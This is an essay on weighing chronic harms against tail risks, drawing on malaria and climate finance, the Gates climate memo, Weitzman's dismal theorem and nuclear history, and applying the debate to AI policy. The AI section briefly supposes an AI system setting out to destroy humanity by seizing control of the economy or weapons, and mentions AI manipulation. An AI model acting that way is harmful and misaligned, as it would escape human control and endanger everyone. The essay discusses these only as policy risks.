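# Chronic harms and tail risks: precedents from climate, public health and nuclear policy, and what they offer AI

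## What chronic harms and tail risks are, and why they compete

Chronic harms and tail risks compete because governments, aid agencies and charities must address both with the same limited money, staff and political attention. A chronic harm recurs or accumulates now, and it affects people who could in principle be counted, such as children who die of malaria or city dwellers who breathe soot. A tail risk is the chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one. The word "tail" refers to the thin end of a probability distribution's graph, where the extreme outcomes lie.

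Expected loss puts chronic harms and tail risks on one scale. It is the size of each possible loss times its probability, summed over all possible losses. An event that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would kill 50 million people has an expected loss of 500,000 lives a year. That is somewhat below malaria's toll in 2024, which the World Health Organization (WHO) put at 610,000 deaths, according to TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*. But malaria kills on that scale every year, whereas the event would, on average, kill nobody in 99 years out of 100 and 50 million people in the other one.

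Opportunity cost is what the same money or effort would have achieved in its best other use. Zawya's *Declining funding undermines Africa’s vision to eliminate malaria* reports a projection by the African Leaders Malaria Alliance, a coalition of heads of state, that a 30% cut in malaria funding could lead to 397,000 extra deaths by 2030, three quarters of them among children under five. The alliance was appealing for money at the time, but its projection still gives an idea of what a donor would give up by moving a sum of that size elsewhere.

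For its National Risk Register, the UK's Cabinet Office defines acute risks as "discrete events requiring an emergency response" and chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, the way of life or national security. In August 2023 the government removed climate change, artificial intelligence and antimicrobial resistance from the register because they were chronic, which Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, described as a major shift. The UK Government later assessed 26 chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The acute and chronic categories only partly match tail risk and chronic harm. A local power cut is acute but not a tail risk, and climate change is classed as chronic even though its worst outcomes are tail risks. According to the analysis, chronic risks can also make acute ones more likely and more serious.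 Antimicrobial resistance, for example, makes outbreaks of infectious disease more dangerous. Two risks can therefore compete for the same budget even when one makes the other worse.

### Three fields and one newer dispute

In climate policy the pair is adaptation and mitigation. Adaptation means reducing the damage from warming, with flood defences or heat-tolerant crops for example, and many of the people who need it have already suffered. Disaster records show that floods and landslides affected 765 million people from 2020 to 2025, 99% of them in low- and middle-income countries, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). Mitigation means cutting the emissions that cause warming. Its benefits come later and are spread over the whole world, and part of its value lies in making extreme warming less likely. The UN Environment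 Programme projects up to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 on current policies. Even its most ambitious pathway has only a 66% chance of holding peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Under Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, rich countries promised a "balance" between adaptation and mitigation in the finance they provide, but they have raised more for mitigation, as Eco-Business' *Five charts which explain the 'gap' in finance for climate adaptation* shows.

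Public health has to weigh routine disease against pandemics. Health agencies estimate how many deaths and lost years of healthy life routine disease causes, and they have tools with a long record for reducing them. Measles killed an estimated 72,000 people in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2000, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026). Pandemic preparedness is spending before an outbreak on surveillance, laboratories, vaccines and plans, some of it against pathogens not yet identified. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a "disease X" pandemic first among six spotlight risks. The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo shows why routine disease and pandemics are hard to compare. It had killed 5,372 people by late November 2026, according to a count published by Africanews. Malaria, at its 2024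 rate, kills that many in a little over three days. Someone who puts present victims first will take that as a reason to keep the money on malaria. Someone who puts preparedness first will answer that malaria deaths do not multiply a hundredfold in a year, but deaths from a new pathogen could.

Nuclear policymakers have to weigh two possible catastrophes, a reactor accident and a war, against the slow toll of everyday radiation and pollution. Indigenous peoples bore much of that toll early on. Governments displaced them to make way for test sites, and employers hired them at low wages to mine and refine uranium, which significantly harmed their health, as Beard and Bronson (2023) recount in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*. Regulators now limit everyday doses by assuming that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose with no safe level (the linear no-threshold model, LNT) and by requiring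 doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pollution matters to nuclear policy because reactors can replace coal plants, whose fine particles also kill. The fear of extinction goes back to the first nuclear tests, when some of the scientists involved asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. That worry soon passed, but after the Second World War many people came to fear that nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they expected most of the victims to die slowly from radiation rather than in the blasts.

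Some people want AI policy to start from documented harms, and others want it to start from possible catastrophe. The first group can point to the AI Incident Database, which holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The second group can argue, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does, that states have a duty of precaution because it may be too late to act by the time the danger is scientifically proven. The dispute extends to the term "AI safety", which people often define to cover only or mainly catastrophic harms from future systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents and opposes this habit. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk also affect priorities in other fields. Longtermists, who hold that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, often name AI as the leading threat to human survival this century.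 If that threat is less likely than they believe, work on poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more attractive, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

### Two programmes

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. In this invented example, Programme A is certain to prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and Programme B lowers the yearly chance of an event that would kill 50 million people from 1.0% to 0.9%.

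The number of expected deaths Programme B prevents is the fall in probability times the size of the loss: 0.001 × 50,000,000 = 50,000 a year, fifty times A's 1,000. If B worked a hundred times less well, lowering the chance only from 1.0% to 0.999%, it would prevent 0.00001 × 50,000,000 = 500 expected deaths a year, half as many as A. The two programmes tie when B lowers the yearly chance by 1,000 ÷ 50,000,000, or 0.002 percentage points (one in 50,000).

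| Yearly chance of the event after Programme B | Expected deaths B prevents per year | Deaths A prevents per year | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 50,000 | 1,000 | B |
| 0.998% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| 0.999% | 500 | 1,000 | A |

So the ranking depends on how much Programme B changes a small probability, and nobody can measure that change well. Even if the 1.0% were known exactly, telling it apart from 0.9% with the usual margin of two standard errors would take between 35,000 and 40,000 years of records. Telling it apart from 0.999% would take about 400 million years. The government would also learn little from watching its own programme. Over fifty years Programme A would save 50,000 people, while the chance of fifty years without an event is about 61% without Programme B and 64% with it. The most likely result either way is that no event happens, and then B's supporters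 will say that it worked and its critics will say that it was never needed.

Nuclear war is a real example of this difficulty. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 were 61%, but add that we may never know the true odds. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 1.4% a year. At that rate, there was a 39% chance of no nuclear war in 66 years. At 0.1% a year, a rate fourteen times lower, the chance was 94%. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only about 2.4, which is weak evidence for choosing between rates that differ so widely. Near misses would provide more evidence, but they can stay hidden. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to fire a nuclear weapon and a junior officer overruled him, and the episode remained largely unknown until 2002.

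Official risk scales are too coarse to settle the matter. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, an earlier edition of the UK register sorted 89 risks into likelihood bands, and the lowest band for events without malicious intent was "less than 0.2%" over five years. The weaker version of Programme B would change the five-year chance by about 0.005 percentage points, a fortieth of the width of that band.

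That leaves expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey in which 272 experts rated AI risks for 2025–2030. For one risk, which concerns people who act on false beliefs, the mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was 12.8% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. The interval describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, which could still be wrong. The experts also rated a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", and the difference between the two scenarios is the kind of quantity that Programme B depends on. The researchers acknowledge that they described the mitigations only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies, which adds noise to the comparison.

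Programme A's effect is uncertain too. Real programmes against chronic harm do not "surely" prevent a round number of deaths, and the tolls themselves are estimates. UNEP, for example, cautions that disaster records undercount the damage from floods. If A prevented only 500 deaths a year, it would tie with the weak version of B. But a trial can measure the effect of a bed net or a vaccine within a few years, and the remaining error is usually some percentage of the effect. B has no comparable trial, and the error in its effect may be a factor of a hundred. The 50 million is also a guess. If the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme, the few largest events can account for most of the total.

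### Where the views part

Arithmetic alone cannot decide between the programmes, and people who accept all of it still disagree. Their disagreements come down to five questions.

1. Are money and attention really shared? The example assumes a single budget. If a treasury would otherwise have spent the money for Programme B on roads, the patients of Programme A lose nothing when B goes ahead. A shrinking budget can also hurt both. President Duma Boko of Botswana, who leads the malaria alliance, wrote that official aid for health in Africa had fallen by 70% in four years, a loss that routine care and preparedness would both feel.

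2. Do experts misstate the tail? In the early 1960s John F. Kennedy predicted perhaps 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s; only ten countries have ever built the weapons, by Beard and Bronson's count. Perhaps he exaggerated the danger, or perhaps his warning and the treaties that followed reduced it, and the count alone cannot separate the two. Agreement among forecasters does not settle the question either. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C by 2100 on current policies, close to UNEP's 2.8°C, but two similar central estimates say little about the chance of 4°C.

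3. Can one policy serve both aims? WHO estimates that making fossil fuel prices reflect the harm to health would save 1.2 million lives a year through cleaner air, and would cut greenhouse gases too, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). A gain of this kind, beyond the purpose for which a government adopts a policy, is a co-benefit. Where co-benefits are large, the choice between A and B may be partly a false one.

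4. Who bears the cost of protection? Uranium miners paid with their health for a deterrent that was supposed to protect everyone. In climate policy, 119 developing countries asked the international fund for loss and damage for $2.8 billion in its first round, against an initial allocation of $342 million. Expected loss is a sum over people, and the same sum can hide very different distributions of harm.

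5. Do the lessons reach AI? *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* offers two reasons for doubt: with AI, unlike climate change, there may be only one chance to get things right, and nuclear weapons are comparatively hard to build. Regulators in older fields learned a good deal from accidents that people survived. Those who want to start from documented harms can reply that AI already has a long list of such accidents, and that a regulator could begin learning from them now.

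## The case for putting present victims first

People who would put present victims first rely on four arguments. Researchers can count present harms but can only estimate the odds of a catastrophe. Many present harms have cheap remedies, and trials have shown how well they work. Investigators can name the parties responsible for a present harm, such as a mining company or a ministry, and courts can make them pay. Finally, making people healthier and wealthier now helps them survive later shocks, including ones nobody foresaw. Some global health specialists reason similarly when they complain that donors overfund pandemic preparedness.

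### The Gates memo

Bill Gates gave the fullest recent statement of this view on 28 October 2025, shortly before COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil. Gates co-founded Microsoft, and his foundation has spent 25 years funding health programmes in poor countries. Gates (2025), in *Three tough truths about climate*, made three claims:

1. Climate change is a serious problem, but it will not end civilisation.
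2. Temperature is not the best measure of progress on climate.
3. Health and prosperity are the best defence against climate change.

Gates aimed the first claim at a "doomsday view" in which warming wrecks civilisation within decades and nothing matters more than limiting it. He expects 2–3°C of warming by 2100 even if the world takes only moderate action. He points out that over ten years the International Energy Agency cut its forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 from 50 billion tons to 30 billion. In his view, the doomsday outlook leads climate advocates to focus on near-term emissions goals, which draws money away from better uses.

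With the second claim, Gates offers a replacement measure, human welfare. He wants the world to deal with climate change, disease and poverty "in proportion to the suffering they cause". Health problems linked to poverty kill about 8 million people a year, while extreme heat kills about 500,000 and natural disasters directly kill another 40,000 to 50,000. That ratio of roughly fifteen to one makes his case look stronger than it is. It compares deaths today, while much of the damage from today's emissions lies ahead. It also counts a child who dies of diarrhoea after a flood as a poverty death, although Gates himself notes that floods spread diarrhoeal disease. Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025) records a discussion among climate scientists whose chair, the journalist Sammy Roth, objected that Gates had left out the millions who die early from fossil fuel pollution. Those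 deaths are a present harm too, and cutting emissions would prevent many of them.

Gates bases the third claim on a projection by the Climate Impact Lab at the University of Chicago. When its researchers accounted for the economic growth expected in poor countries this century, projected deaths from climate change fell by more than half. Gates concludes that faster growth would save still more people, and that "development is adaptation". Vaccines fit the same reasoning, because a child who does not die of measles is more likely to survive a drought or a heat wave. But a large share of the projected deaths remains even with growth, so the projection supports development as a defence without showing that it is enough. Kristie Ebi, a public health and climate scientist, agreed that the UN talks should focus on human well-being, but thought Gates was assuming a world in which only clean technology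 changes.

Gates is most persuasive on cost. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, by his account. That is about $1,160 a life. He adds that other estimates for vaccines are under $5,000. He told reporters that aid money should have to clear a "very high" bar, and that a project costing several million dollars to remove 10,000 tons of emissions "just doesn't make the cut". At $3 million, such a project would cost $300 a ton. The same $3 million would save about 2,600 lives at Gavi's average cost, or 600 at $5,000 each. The Gavi figure is an average over 25 years, and reaching the children who are still unvaccinated probably costs more. Even so, the gap is wide enough that it would remain if these estimates were off by a good deal.

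At the same press meeting, Gates made the remark that drew most of the anger: "I'll let the temperature go up 0.1 degree to get rid of malaria" (McDermott, 2025, *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing*). Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year. Gates did not estimate the harm from an extra tenth of a degree of warming, although he wrote that every tenth avoided is "hugely beneficial". A rule that favours whatever researchers can measure will tend to wrongly treat uncounted harms like this one as zero.

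### The climate scientists' reply

Many climate scientists answered that Gates had attacked a straw man. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University told the Covering Climate Now discussion that he was right about extinction, but that she had never seen a scientific paper predicting it for this century or the next couple. Scientists say instead that suffering grows with each tenth of a degree of warming. Some people do hold the doomsday view, though. Mann (2025), a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and one of Gates's sharpest critics, devoted part of his reply in *Nature* to writers who say it may be too late to act. Gates did not show that such people decide how climate money is spent.

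Hayhoe also rejected the choice itself. She said Gates treats climate change as the last in a row of buckets, behind poverty, hunger and disease, when it is "the hole in every bucket". Mann called the idea that climate action must come at the expense of health "a provable fallacy", since warming will make malaria and pandemics worse. They are right that the problems are linked, but a donor who accepts that warming spreads malaria must still decide whether the next dollar does more against malaria as a bed net or as a solar panel. Mann also doubted that anyone can "get rid of malaria" in a rapidly warming world, which is a fair objection to Gates's optimism. It has less force against Gates's hypothetical trade, in which malaria is already gone and an extra tenth of a degree could not make it worse.

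Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at Berkeley Earth, made a more damaging objection in Skeptical Science's *On the Gates climate memo*. Current policies point to about 2.7°C of warming, but the same emissions could bring 3.7°C or even more than 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than the central estimate. Gates allows for this, saying that clean technology would have to advance faster if new evidence showed that warming will be much worse. Hausfather replies that scientists will not know how sensitive the climate is until it is too late to change course. If he is right, waiting for that evidence is much riskier than it looks. Worland (2025), in *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo*, agreed with much of Gates's advice on spending but also faulted him for passing over tipping points and other extreme outcomes.

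Hulme, a geographer who has long criticised alarmism about climate, sided with Gates. Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, wrote "I fully agree" under the three claims, but his restatements of them go somewhat further. Gates values every tenth of a degree of warming avoided but does not want temperature to be the main measure. Hulme thinks controlling global temperature is a poor policy target and can become a bad one. He would replace it with a wider set of goals, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and includes ecological welfare among them. This partly answers Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton, who accepted human well-being as the main aim of policy but asked what would become of the natural world.

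Part of the dispute is over how much future lives should count. Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Gates's Controversial COP Challenge* presents the choice as one between a life now and a life later, which depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which future benefits are marked down each year. At 2%, a life saved in fifty years counts for 37% of a life saved today. At 5%, it counts for 9%. Gates names no rate, but he could value future lives equally and still spend first on vaccines. He believes that clean technology will cut emissions anyway and that richer people will suffer less from the warming that remains, though his critics doubt both beliefs.

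### Who faces the trade

Whether the choice is false depends on who is choosing, and most governments do not face it in the form Gates gave it. The world spent more than $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, Hausfather notes, and middle- and high-income countries spent the great majority of it on their own power stations, grids and cars. A finance ministry that cancelled a wind subsidy would probably not send the savings to a malaria clinic abroad. President Trump welcomed the memo as proof that he had won a war on the "Climate Change Hoax", but Axios' *Bill Gates defends contentious climate shift* (2025) reports that Gates called this "a gigantic misreading". Trump's administration had paused most foreign aid payments that July.

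Gates faces this trade-off. *Bill Gates doesn’t regret his controversial climate memo* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that he told an audience at Caltech he had moved some of his effort from preventing climate change to reducing disease and malnutrition. But he also said that his funding for both causes was rising, so he has not had to cut one to fund the other.

Aid ministries are the best test of this trade-off. Gates told his critics that foreign aid budgets often do involve a choice between climate and health. *The Distorting Effects of Bilateral Climate Finance for Mitigation on ODA* (Hos and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2025) found that projects with cutting emissions as a principal or significant aim received $28.1 billion a year in 2022–23, or 20% of the aid that donor governments allocate directly to recipient countries. The share was 48% in Japan, 35% in France and 2% in the United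 States, so some donors have money they could move from mitigation to health.

Less of the climate aid could buy vaccines than the total suggests. About 70% of it was loans and other debt, much of it for transport and energy projects that are meant to repay the lender. A vaccination campaign earns no revenue to repay a loan. Only 5% of the money that donors assigned to particular countries went to low-income ones, about $1.1 billion a year, compared with 25% of other aid. Hausfather accepts that there is a real trade-off for this part, which he calls relatively modest, and he would put adaptation and development before mitigation in the poorest countries. But at Gates's prices even a modest sum could save many lives. If all $1.1 billion were grants and saving a life cost $5,000, it would save 220,000 people a year, more than a third of the number malaria kills.

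The recent fall in health aid has other causes. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that health aid will fall by 29–46% between 2024 and 2026, and aid for malaria control by up to 59.6%. The OECD lists tight public finances, defence spending and domestic priorities among the reasons for the cuts, and does not mention climate programmes. The United States, which accounted for 70% of the fall in total aid in 2025, had been spending almost none of its aid on mitigation. Aid for energy is also projected to fall, by 22.6%. That smaller drop does not show that donors protected energy at the expense of health, because the OECD estimated each sector's figures by applying donors' 2024 spending patterns to their new totals.

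Other evidence gives Gates some support. In 2009, rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance on top of aid, but Worley (2023) reported an analysis which found that they were taking the money from their aid budgets. Public climate finance fell by only 2.6% in 2024, to $101.6 billion, according to *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). The OECD recorded an 8.5% fall in aid that year. Donors may have protected climate money from the cuts, though the climate total also includes lending by development banks. Shi (2025) expects little protection, because the main donors have climate targets inside their aid budgets, so climate programmes shrink when those budgets do.

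### The argument applied to AI

The same dispute broke out over AI in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. Since they had not, most of them presumably believed that the danger depended on a further scientific advance, which nobody could predict. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan concluded that governments should give more weight to the harms that AI was already causing and could already reduce.

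A danger that has not yet arrived is less urgent only if there will be time to prepare once it is nearer. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that an AI system that set out to destroy humanity would need something like a fully automated economy or control of weapons of mass destruction, and that people would see either of these "checkpoints" coming. Their case depends on that warning, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* starts from the opposite premise, that states may get only one chance. Both 2023-era judgements of how far off the danger lay also concerned systems of GPT-4's generation, and they need checking against today's systems.

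Richards and colleagues add that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that researchers have limited attention. They say people already accept this trade-off with asteroids, spending little on deflection even though a large strike could end humanity, because other problems are more pressing. They compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. The comparison works against treating extinction as infinitely bad, but not against an ordinary calculation of expected loss, where the stakes are large but finite and present harms can still take priority if extinction is improbable enough.

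They also write that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, and that "the converse is not true". Limited attention does not explain this asymmetry, because a regulator who spends the year on biased hiring software does not spend it on the control of advanced systems. They would have to show that fear of extinction distorts judgement more than other concerns do, which would require experiments on how people respond to such warnings.

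Of the four arguments for present victims, the one about responsible parties applies best to AI. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but a fairly small number of companies build the leading AI systems, and the organisations that use them to screen job applicants or track faces can be identified. Lazar and colleagues argue that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to gather power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were calling for rules that would entrench their own position. The same companies would also be responsible for a catastrophe, so a law that held them accountable could address both present harms and catastrophic risks.

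The argument from measurement applies only partly to AI. The AI Incident Database mixes harms with near misses, and nobody can use it to calculate a yearly toll like the one for malaria. Some present harms could also become catastrophic. Richards and colleagues name disinformation as a present danger, and the experts in the Delphi study saw a real chance of catastrophic harm from people acting on false beliefs.

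In AI, the case for putting present victims first is weakest on cheap, proven remedies. Lazar and colleagues say that society can reduce present risks now, but they give no costs or measured effects. Richards and colleagues point to the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and World Economic Forum recommendations for solutions to problems such as facial recognition and faked images, but both are statements of principle. Neither essay offers anything comparable to a vaccine with a price per life saved, so an AI regulator who starts from present harms cannot yet claim the advantage that makes Gates's case so strong.

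Practice in dealing with present harms may protect against later AI risks, loosely as health and wealth protect people against other dangers. Lazar and colleagues doubt that a society that neglects AI's present risks would cope any better with later ones. They want institutions that reduce existing risks and can adapt to new ones, and they would apply the precautionary principle to dangers that have not yet appeared. Richards and colleagues likewise support some research on extinction, and they expect work on detecting manipulation by AI systems to be useful soon. How much practice helps depends on how closely later failures resemble earlier ones and on which rules are chosen, since reducing present harms can conflict with preventing later ones. For example, Richards and colleagues note that limits on the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading but could also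 make it harder for outsiders to examine the models and for small firms to compete with large ones.

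## The case for spending on catastrophes that may never come

Gates and Hausfather disagree over waiting for evidence of extreme warming because they disagree about how much weight a government should give to outcomes that nobody has observed. People who put present victims first prefer to address harms that researchers can measure. Their opponents see poor measurement as a reason for more caution, because a danger that is hard to estimate may be far larger than the best estimate.

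### Fat tails

The normal distribution, or bell curve, describes quantities such as people's heights, which hardly ever take extreme values. Student's t distribution has a similar shape with thicker ends. Statisticians use it when they have only a few observations from which to estimate how spread out a quantity is. Its "degrees of freedom" are roughly the number of those observations. The table compares a standard normal distribution with a t distribution that has three degrees of freedom.

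| Units above the centre | Chance of landing beyond, normal | Chance of landing beyond, t with three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% (1 in 740) | 2.9% (1 in 35) |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.77% (1 in 130) |
| 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | 0.11% (1 in 940) |

The gap in the first row is partly due to this t distribution being wider overall. Shrinking it until both curves have the same standard deviation reduces its chance of landing beyond three units to 0.69%, still five times the normal figure. The more important difference is how fast the chances fall. Moving from five units to ten divides the t distribution's chance by about seven and the normal distribution's by nearly 40,000 trillion. A tail is fat when probability falls more slowly than exponentially, as it does in the t distribution. The two curves look much alike near the centre, so ordinary outcomes give little help in telling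 which one describes the extremes.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) used this difference to challenge how economists weighed the costs and benefits of climate policy. He called his result the "dismal theorem". His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries ahead. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption, C, is whatever remains after climate damage. Nobody knows C, so the model treats its natural logarithm as a random variable.

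Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution of unknown width. Researchers have to infer the width from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman likened to the findings of separate scientific studies. The true width might be greater than their estimate, so a careful forecaster averages over all the widths that fit the evidence. Averaging these normal curves produces a t distribution. More evidence thins its tail, but no finite amount makes it normal.

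Economists call the value of an extra unit of consumption marginal utility. They often assume constant relative risk aversion, meaning that rich and poor people are equally averse to gambling a given percentage of their consumption. The utility function is then U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), and marginal utility is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to 1% of today's level.

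A fall of five units in the logarithm of consumption leaves 0.7% of today's consumption, and a fall of ten units leaves about 0.005%. Between those points, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises 22,000-fold. If the t distribution in the table applies, the probability drops only sevenfold, so the deeper fall adds more to the expected marginal value of consumption than the milder one, and still deeper falls add even more. That expected value therefore has no finite limit. With the normal distribution, probability falls fast enough to keep it finite.

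Taken literally, an infinite expected value means that society should give up almost everything it has for any policy that adds to consumption in the worst futures. Weitzman instead took it to mean that an analyst must cut off the sum somewhere, and that the cutoff then determines the answer. In his own model he set a minimum level of consumption, based on a number like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, close to common estimates for one person's life, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%.

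In his example, a catastrophe that ends life has a 0.5% probability. With the higher value, society should pay 83% of its consumption to avoid it. Putting the lower value into the same formula gives 33%. Economists cannot determine by experiment which value is right.

The theorem applies only where losses have no known limit, and Weitzman had to argue that climate change is such a case. He used 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Across the studies, the warming with a 5% chance of being exceeded averaged 7°C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that a warmer planet would release from frozen soils and similar stores. Doubled carbon dioxide alone would cause about 1.2°C of warming, and feedbacks raise this to 1.2/(1−g), where g is their combined strength. Warming of 7°C implies a g of about 0.83. Adding 0.067 for the released gases, an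 estimate from a study of Antarctic ice, raises the warming to about 11.5°C.

From this he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, after roughly two centuries. He called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They look high today because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

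*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed probability curve for climate sensitivity. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4% chance of 10°C or more, while the thin-tailed one gives 7 in 10 million. An analyst who picks the thin-tailed curve for convenience has therefore almost ruled out catastrophe before doing any calculations.

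### Objections and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, rejected the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. That assumption, which follows from constant relative risk aversion with η above 1, implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is one in ten billion or far smaller. In practice, societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention costs too much.

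He also doubted that the tail is fat enough to make the average infinite. That depends on how slowly probability falls as losses grow and on how strongly people dislike risk (η). Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. His estimates of k, the rate at which larger falls become rarer, ranged from about 4.2 for falls of 15% or more to 2.4 for the few collapses of over 70%. At k = 3, the expected marginal value becomes infinite only if η is at least 4, more than economists normally observe. This evidence has a serious gap, because every country in the sample that collapsed could still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, which would be impossible in a global catastrophe.

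On climate itself, Nordhaus objected that one cannot average the 95th percentiles of separate studies, because a small, imprecise study then counts as much as a large one. He also proposed a physical ceiling on warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, based on a 400,000-year ice record from Vostok in Antarctica in which temperature and carbon dioxide move together. A simple fit to that record gives no more than about 12°C, and it overstates the effect of the gas because warming also releases carbon dioxide. If that ceiling holds, the tail ends there and the average is finite.

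In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2010) accepted that the distribution of warming might have a fat tail, but argued that marginal utility should become very large, not infinite, as consumption nears zero. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution, each with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. In his model, consumption equals 1/(1+T), where T is warming in degrees Celsius, so 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption. With η = 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 13 times its value without warming if the tail is thin, and infinite if the tail is fat. If marginal utility stops rising at some temperature, both values are finite, and the thin-tailed one can be higher.

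His equations also show how much the choice of ceiling matters. The table applies them with four different ceilings.

| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Loss of consumption at that point | Expected marginal value, fat tail | Expected marginal value, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| 20°C | 95% | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| 50°C | 98% | 39.3 | 13.0 |

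Pindyck is right that a ceiling on temperature removes the infinity, and with a ceiling at 10°C the shape of the tail hardly matters. But as the ceiling rises past 10°C, the thin-tailed figure barely changes while the fat-tailed figure keeps climbing. Weitzman had anticipated the objection, writing that anyone can replace infinity with a finite number, but that the number will depend on "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand". He thought a limit on temperature would not help much either, because nobody knows how much harm 10°C would do.

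To show how little economists know about that harm, Weitzman used Nordhaus's DICE, the best-known economic model of climate change. Its damage formula, extended to 10°C of warming, gives a loss of 19% of world output. Two centuries of growth at 2% a year would then leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Yet warming of 11–12°C could expose more than half of today's population to spells of heat that would kill a person in about six hours. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures.

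Nordhaus also made a stronger objection, that the theorem contains no policy. A government needs to know how far its spending would shrink the tail. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the budget, however dreadful they are. Weitzman agreed that the key questions are how much it costs to slim the tail and how much "bad fat" the money removes, and he admitted that he did not know how much more caution the theorem justified.

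It is also hard to use the theorem to divide money between dangers. Weitzman listed about half a dozen others that might be as bad as extreme climate change, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". If each has an unlimited expected loss, none ranks above the others. He put climate first on other grounds. For example, astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and he estimated that his 1% chance of 20°C of warming was about 10,000 times the chance of a large impact over the same two centuries, but he made no such comparison for runaway computer systems.

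### Cost-benefit analysis for people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes without assuming infinite losses or appealing to distant generations. They support longtermism but think its best-known argument goes too far. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, the argument implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would not accept. They therefore use the method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

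Agencies estimate what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, often from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, a sum called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range starting at about $7 million.

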